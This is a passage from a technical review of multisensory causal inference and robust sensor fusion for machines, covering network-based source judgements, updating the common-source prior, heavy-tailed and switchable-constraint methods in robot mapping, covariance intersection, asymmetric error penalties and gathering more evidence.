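| Audio only | 24.6° | 16.6° | 25.7° |
| Trained on both together | 22.2° | 19.1° | 22.9° |
| Causal inference added afterwards | 24.2° | 13.8° | 26.0° |

The jointly trained network had the lowest error overall, but for visible sources its error was higher than with sound alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network did not learn when to use the picture. That may be too strong, because in 74% of cases it correctly classified sources as on or off screen, compared with 76% for causal inference. It also had lower error than the audio network on off-screen sounds, where the picture doesn't show the source, so joint training may have improved how it processed the sound.

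A network can also learn from examples to judge whether two signals share a cause. Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, trained one on 64,000 combinations of moving images and simulated inner-ear signals. It judged correctly about 85% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It still made errors near the boundary between the two cases. When it attributed both signals to one event, its estimate of its own motion shifted towards the motion in the picture, much as a passenger in a stationary train can feel it move when the next train leaves. The training labels also limited what it could learn. Rideaux and colleagues labelled two signals as one event whenever their velocities differed by less than the median difference, even if the motions were unrelated and matched by chance.

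In *Closing the loop on multisensory interactions*, Tong, Parisi and colleagues (2018) instead set a simulated network's connections by formula. Its location estimates closely matched those of a causal inference observer, with an R² of 0.991. The prior for a common source is a separate input, so a designer can adjust it, but the right setting depends on signal strength. According to their fitted equations, if the visual signal became 1% stronger and nothing else changed, a network set to a prior of 0.5 could behave as if the prior were about 0.86. Tong and colleagues assume that another network would supply the correction.

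Physical robots can separate conflicting cues without calculating probabilities. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, an iCub robot did this with the seen and felt positions of its hand.

When signals change over time, exact causal inference can become impractical. Ghosh and Butler describe a task in which a simulated predator judges the direction of prey that emits signals only in brief bursts. Researchers can write down the Bayesian solution but cannot feasibly compute it. Networks with memory learned the task and did significantly better than networks without memory. However, networks that differ only in their random starting values may learn different solutions, so test results for one network may not apply to another.

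### Updating the common-source prior during operation

A causal inference system could update its prior probability that two signals share a source as it works, but the choice of prior strongly affects the result. The table shows this effect for the earlier example, with a light at 0 degrees and a sound at 10 degrees.

| Prior for one source | Probability of one source after the readings | Estimated position of the sound |
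|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 8.0° |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 5.9° |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 3.1° |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.1° |

If a run of matching lights and sounds raises the prior from 0.5 to 0.8, the error for the next mismatched pair grows from 4.1 to 6.9 degrees.

People's expectations have a similar effect. Gau and Noppeney (2016), in *How prior expectations shape multisensory perception*, found that the McGurk effect was more common when the surrounding syllables matched. In *A phonologically congruent sound boosts a visual target into perceptual awareness*, a mismatched spoken letter had more influence on what people reported seeing if the previous pair of spoken and visual letters had matched.

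Boyce and colleagues, citing Gau and Noppeney, recommend that a machine's stored expectations be revisable, but not while the machine is operating. Designers who need live updating should avoid an optimal strategy, because the machine could start treating unrelated sights and sounds as one event.

This advice is sound for some kinds of updating, but not all. If matching pairs really have become more common, the higher prior lowers the average error, and a machine that keeps the old prior has a mismatched model. The conference unit had this problem when it moved to a new room.

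Updating the prior is more dangerous when the machine learns from its own decisions. Suppose half of all events have one source and the machine starts with the correct prior of 0.5. It counts an event as having one source whenever it calculates that this is more probable, then uses the share of such events as its new prior. With the noise figures in the example, it often counts close pairs from separate sources as having one source, and the prior rises to about two thirds. The sound at 10 degrees then appears at about 4.5 degrees. If the noise figures are right, adding up the probabilities instead of the yes-or-no decisions keeps the prior near 0.5.

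Noise can also make updating unpredictable. In *Repeated exposure to either consistently spatiotemporally congruent or consistently incongruent audiovisual stimuli*, Hong, Badde and Landy (2022) measured how 17 people combined lights and sounds before and after a series of matching or mismatched pairs. For most of them, the best-fitting model had a prior that changed, but only six people's priors shifted in the direction of the pairs they had experienced. Simulations suggested that the direction might depend on sensory noise. The same is plausible for a machine, since a noisy microphone can make matching pairs seem far apart.

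Updating a belief that two signals share a source is safer while the same pair continues than applying that belief to the next pair. *A deep active inference model of the rubber-hand illusion* (2020) describes a simulated model that updates, after each seen and felt touch, the probability that the visible hand produced both signals. Between touches, that probability decays. Without the decay, the model could apply a strong belief about one hand to a different hand.

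### Robust estimation and surprising readings

The fusion formula and the standard Kalman filter are optimal for Gaussian noise, which almost never produces a reading 10 SDs from the truth. If one does occur, it can shift the estimate a long way. A heavy-tailed noise model allows for occasional large errors by giving a reading less weight the further it lies from the estimate. For Student's t distribution, a common choice, the weight is

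weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + r²)

where r is the distance in SDs and ν controls how common large errors are. With ν = 4, a reading 1 SD away gets full weight and one 10 SDs away gets about 5%.

Robots that build maps need this protection because different places can look alike, a problem called perceptual aliasing. A robot estimates its path from its own movements (odometry) and corrects that estimate when it recognises a place it has visited before. Suppose it has driven 100 m along a corridor, with an odometry SD of 2 m. A doorway looks like the one where it started, so its camera software reports that the robot is back at the start, with an SD of 0.1 m. Ordinary fusion gives this false match 99.75% of the weight and places the robot 25 cm from the start.

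Switchable constraints let the mapping program turn such a match down. The program chooses a position and a switch s, between 0 and 1, that minimise

odometry error² + s² × match error² + k × (1 − s)²

with errors measured in SDs and k as the penalty for ignoring a match. Keeping the false match fully on costs about 2,500, because the robot's position then disagrees with its odometry by nearly 100 m. If k is 1, turning the match off costs only about 1. *AEROS* (2021) points out two drawbacks of the method. It adds a variable for every match, and it stops working well when false matches become too common relative to true ones.

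Robust methods can also fail if they start from a bad estimate. If five readings of a distance are 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 20 and 31 m, their average is 16.2 m. Discarding every reading more than 1 m from that average would discard all five. A more gradual rule would first discard only the 31, which brings the average down to 12.5 m, and then the 20, which leaves 10.0 m. Graduated non-convexity applies the same idea with weights, starting with a tolerant rule and making it stricter as it recalculates the estimate. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (Yang, Antonante et al., 2019) found that the method coped with 70–80% false measurements in tasks that included mapping. It can succeed even when most readings are false, because false readings, unlike true ones, usually don't agree with each other.

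Teams have used these methods outside the laboratory. *Present and Future of SLAM in Extreme Underground Environments* (2022) reports on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots explored tunnels and caves. Team CoSTAR used graduated non-convexity in the final and produced accurate maps while rejecting up to 90% of place matches as false. Another system, *DOOR-SLAM* (2019), checked whether place matches were consistent with each other, using laser data from two robots in an earlier round of the contest. The check greatly improved the map, but one false match remained.

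Olivastri, Pretto and Fischer (2026), in *TACO*, describe a program that tests each match as it arrives and periodically re-examines the ones it accepted, using switchable constraints. It succeeded in over 90% of two-dimensional problems and 83% of three-dimensional ones when up to half the matches were false.

None of this guarantees the right answer. According to *SPARSER* (2026), finding a provably best solution when some measurements are false remains an open problem. False readings that agree with each other are even harder to handle. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) finds that the leading methods handle look-alike places very well but cannot reliably identify a robot that sends deliberately misleading data.

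Robust methods can also reject a reading that is surprising but true. Suppose the robot in the corridor really is back at the start, and a fault in its odometry produced the false 100 m. The readings are the same as before, so the mapping program again turns off the match, although this time the match is right.

A heavy-tailed model would not have saved the Hakuto-R lander either. In the earlier altitude example, a Student's t model with ν = 4 would have moved the estimate about 3 cm in response to the 3,000 m jump, which is hardly different from rejecting the reading. A system could avoid this failure by keeping the readings it rejects and checking whether they support another explanation, such as a drop in the ground. For this to work on Hakuto-R, the lander's designers would have had to include cliffs among the possible explanations.

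### Cues with unknown correlation

Fusion formulas usually assume that cues have independent errors. Suppose one robot sends a position estimate with a variance of 4 to another robot, which sends it back as if it were new. If the first robot combines the two copies with the standard formula, it gets a variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/4) = 2, even though the second copy adds no information.

Covariance intersection avoids this false confidence. It combines estimates a and b, with variances A and B, as follows:

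1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

estimate = P × (ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B)

Here P is the reported variance and ω is a number between 0 and 1, usually chosen to make P small. For the two copies, 1/P is 1/4 whatever ω is, so the variance stays at 4. If A and B are not too small, the reported variance is never too small, however the errors are related. For example, the average of two readings with variance 4 and correlation ρ has a true variance of 2(1 + ρ), which never exceeds 4.

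Covariance intersection overstates the uncertainty when the errors are independent. For two cues that each have a variance of 4, it reports a variance of 4 where 2 would be correct, which makes the SD about 41% too large. With a single quantity to estimate, it keeps only the more reliable cue. It is more useful when the cues are precise in different directions. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 sideways and 25 in depth, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection then reports a variance of 1.9 in both directions, compared with 0.96 for ordinary fusion of independent errors.

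It also doesn't prevent errors caused by wrongly assuming that a light and a sound share a source. With the light at 0 degrees and the sound at 10, it would use the camera alone and place the sound at 0. A designer might therefore need several remedies. Bauer, Dávila-Chacón and Wermter (2014), in *Modeling development of natural multi-sensory integration using neural self-organisation*, gave a humanoid robot a network that learns how noisy each input is without being told the true positions. This could help when noise estimates are wrong, but the network still assumes that the inputs have uncorrelated noise and come from one source.

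### Penalising dangerous errors more

A designer can change the penalties for errors without changing the probabilities. When the conference unit's microphone reports seat B, the posterior probability is 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. If the penalty for missing B is more than 1.7 times the penalty for missing A, the unit should choose B. It would then be right equally often for both people, but its overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

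A worst-case criterion minimises the largest expected error over all the situations the designer wants to cover. The next table applies it to the earlier speed sensor, with a prior SD of 10 and a noise SD of 5, for speeds up to 30 in either direction. The table includes only rules that multiply the reading by a fixed weight.

| Rule | Weight on the reading | Mean squared error, averaged over the prior | Mean squared error at speed 30 |
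|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.80 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| Lowest worst-case error | 0.97 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Raw reading | 1.00 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Here the worst-case rule more than halves the error for the fastest objects but raises the average error by about a fifth. It would be a poor choice if fast objects were both extremely rare and harmless.

The penalty can also depend on the direction of an error. Suppose a vehicle estimates that an obstacle is 20 m away, with an SD of 2 m. If overestimating the distance is penalised nine times as heavily per metre as underestimating it, the best output is 17.4 m. The vehicle would overestimate the distance only 10% of the time instead of 50%, but the mean squared error would rise from 4 to 10.6 m².

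This cautious figure should affect only the decision to brake. If mapping software used it as a measurement, it would place obstacles about 2.6 m too close on average. The active inference controller whose position estimate was biased towards its goal had a similar problem, because it mixed preferences with beliefs. A safer design keeps the posterior unchanged and applies the penalties only when the machine chooses an action.

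People seem to adjust to such incentives. Boyce and colleagues describe an experiment in which sounds on one side earned a higher reward, and the ventriloquist effect was smaller on that side. They also call for research into when optimal integration is unsuitable for machines, but they don't report testing whether changing the loss function reduces the errors.

### Getting better evidence

Taking more readings can reduce errors that reweighting the first ones cannot remove. The next table shows what happens if the machine averages several independent readings of the light at 0 degrees and the sound at 10 degrees before inferring whether they share a source. As before, the table assumes that the averages equal the true positions and that the prior for one source is 0.5.

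| Readings from each sensor | Probability of one source | Estimated position of the sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 5.9° |
| 2 | 0.10 | 8.6° |
| 4 | 0.003 | 9.7° |
| 10 | Less than 0.001 | 9.9° |

The machine has to combine the readings before it decides, because averaging ten separate answers would leave most of the bias in place. Combining readings would also help the conference unit, since two independent reports of seat B in a row would raise the probability of B to 58%. Boyce and colleagues recommend accumulating evidence instead of deciding from a snapshot. But collecting ten readings at ten per second takes one second, during which a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 10 m.

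A vehicle can misjudge its location from a single picture even when it has a good map. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes a recorded route where window blinds had moved since the mapping run. For several frames in a row, the nine best-matching map images all came from the wrong place. The proposed method therefore also uses its accumulated estimate of the vehicle's position to choose which map images to compare.

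Sound from an event 34 m away takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records the event about three frames before the microphones do. A machine that pairs signals by arrival time would match the sound to the wrong frames. Boyce and colleagues advise designers to account for such delays and for differences in processing time, and warn against relying on timing alone to decide which signals belong together.

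Sensors also need to give matching directions for the same object. Oess and Neumann built a robotic platform that learns to align its map of sounds with its camera images, and it can adapt if the inputs change. But a persistent visual error could spread to the sound map. Tong and colleagues describe this in people as the ventriloquism aftereffect. After repeated exposure to a displaced light, people continue to mislocate sounds when the light is gone. The simulated network in their study does the same, although its calibration drifts back when no signals arrive.

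An additional sensor helps most if its errors have different causes from those of the existing sensors. *You've Got to Feel It To Believe It* (2024) combines a robot's visual guess about an object or surface with a physical property measured by touch. One touch measurement improved classification in simulation, and hardware demonstrations supported the result. But touch is slower than sight, and the robot has to reach the object first.

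A machine can also move to distinguish between two explanations that fit the same input. A circle turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks the same as an ellipse that faces the camera and is half as wide as it is tall. If the camera moves 20 degrees round towards the front of the circle, the circle's width grows to 77% of its height, while the ellipse's shrinks to 47%. Similarly, two microphones may not distinguish a sound source 30 degrees to the right in front from one at the same angle behind. If the machine turns 10 degrees to the right, the source in front appears at 20 degrees and the one behind at 40. These calculations ignore noise and assume that the object or sound source stays still.

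### Training on conflicts and cataloguing risky conditions

Training a network only on matching sights and sounds doesn't teach it to detect a mismatch. Designers can add mismatched pairs, as Rideaux and colleagues did, or remove one input from some training examples. The two methods teach different skills. Removing the video teaches a speech recogniser to work from sound alone, but it doesn't teach the recogniser to ignore lip movements that don't match the speech.

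The correct answers for the mismatched pairs must come from the actual state of the world, not from people's judgements. Parisi and colleagues trained their robot on such judgements, and it learned to reproduce human errors.

The share of mismatched pairs in training also matters, because a network can learn it as a prior. If half of the training pairs conflict but only 5% do in use, such a network would behave as if the prior probability of a common source were 0.5 instead of 0.95. When a light and sound both come from 0 degrees and noise makes the microphones read 5 degrees, it would place the sound at 1.6 degrees instead of 0.3. If the network outputs a probability of a common source, designers can correct this without retraining, in this example by multiplying the odds of a common source by 19.

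Clean speech may belong in the catalogue of risky conditions that Boyce and colleagues propose. In tests of the speech recogniser AV-HuBERT on clean speech, lip movements hardly improved accuracy, while mismatched lips produced McGurk errors. A recogniser that ignored lip movements whenever the sound was clean could avoid most of those errors with little loss of accuracy. But ignoring lip movements in heavy babble would nearly triple the error rate, so the recogniser would have to judge the noise level reliably.

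Like a set of probes, a catalogue can include only known conditions. It would also need updating when designers replace a sensor or retrain a network, because either change could alter which conditions cause errors.
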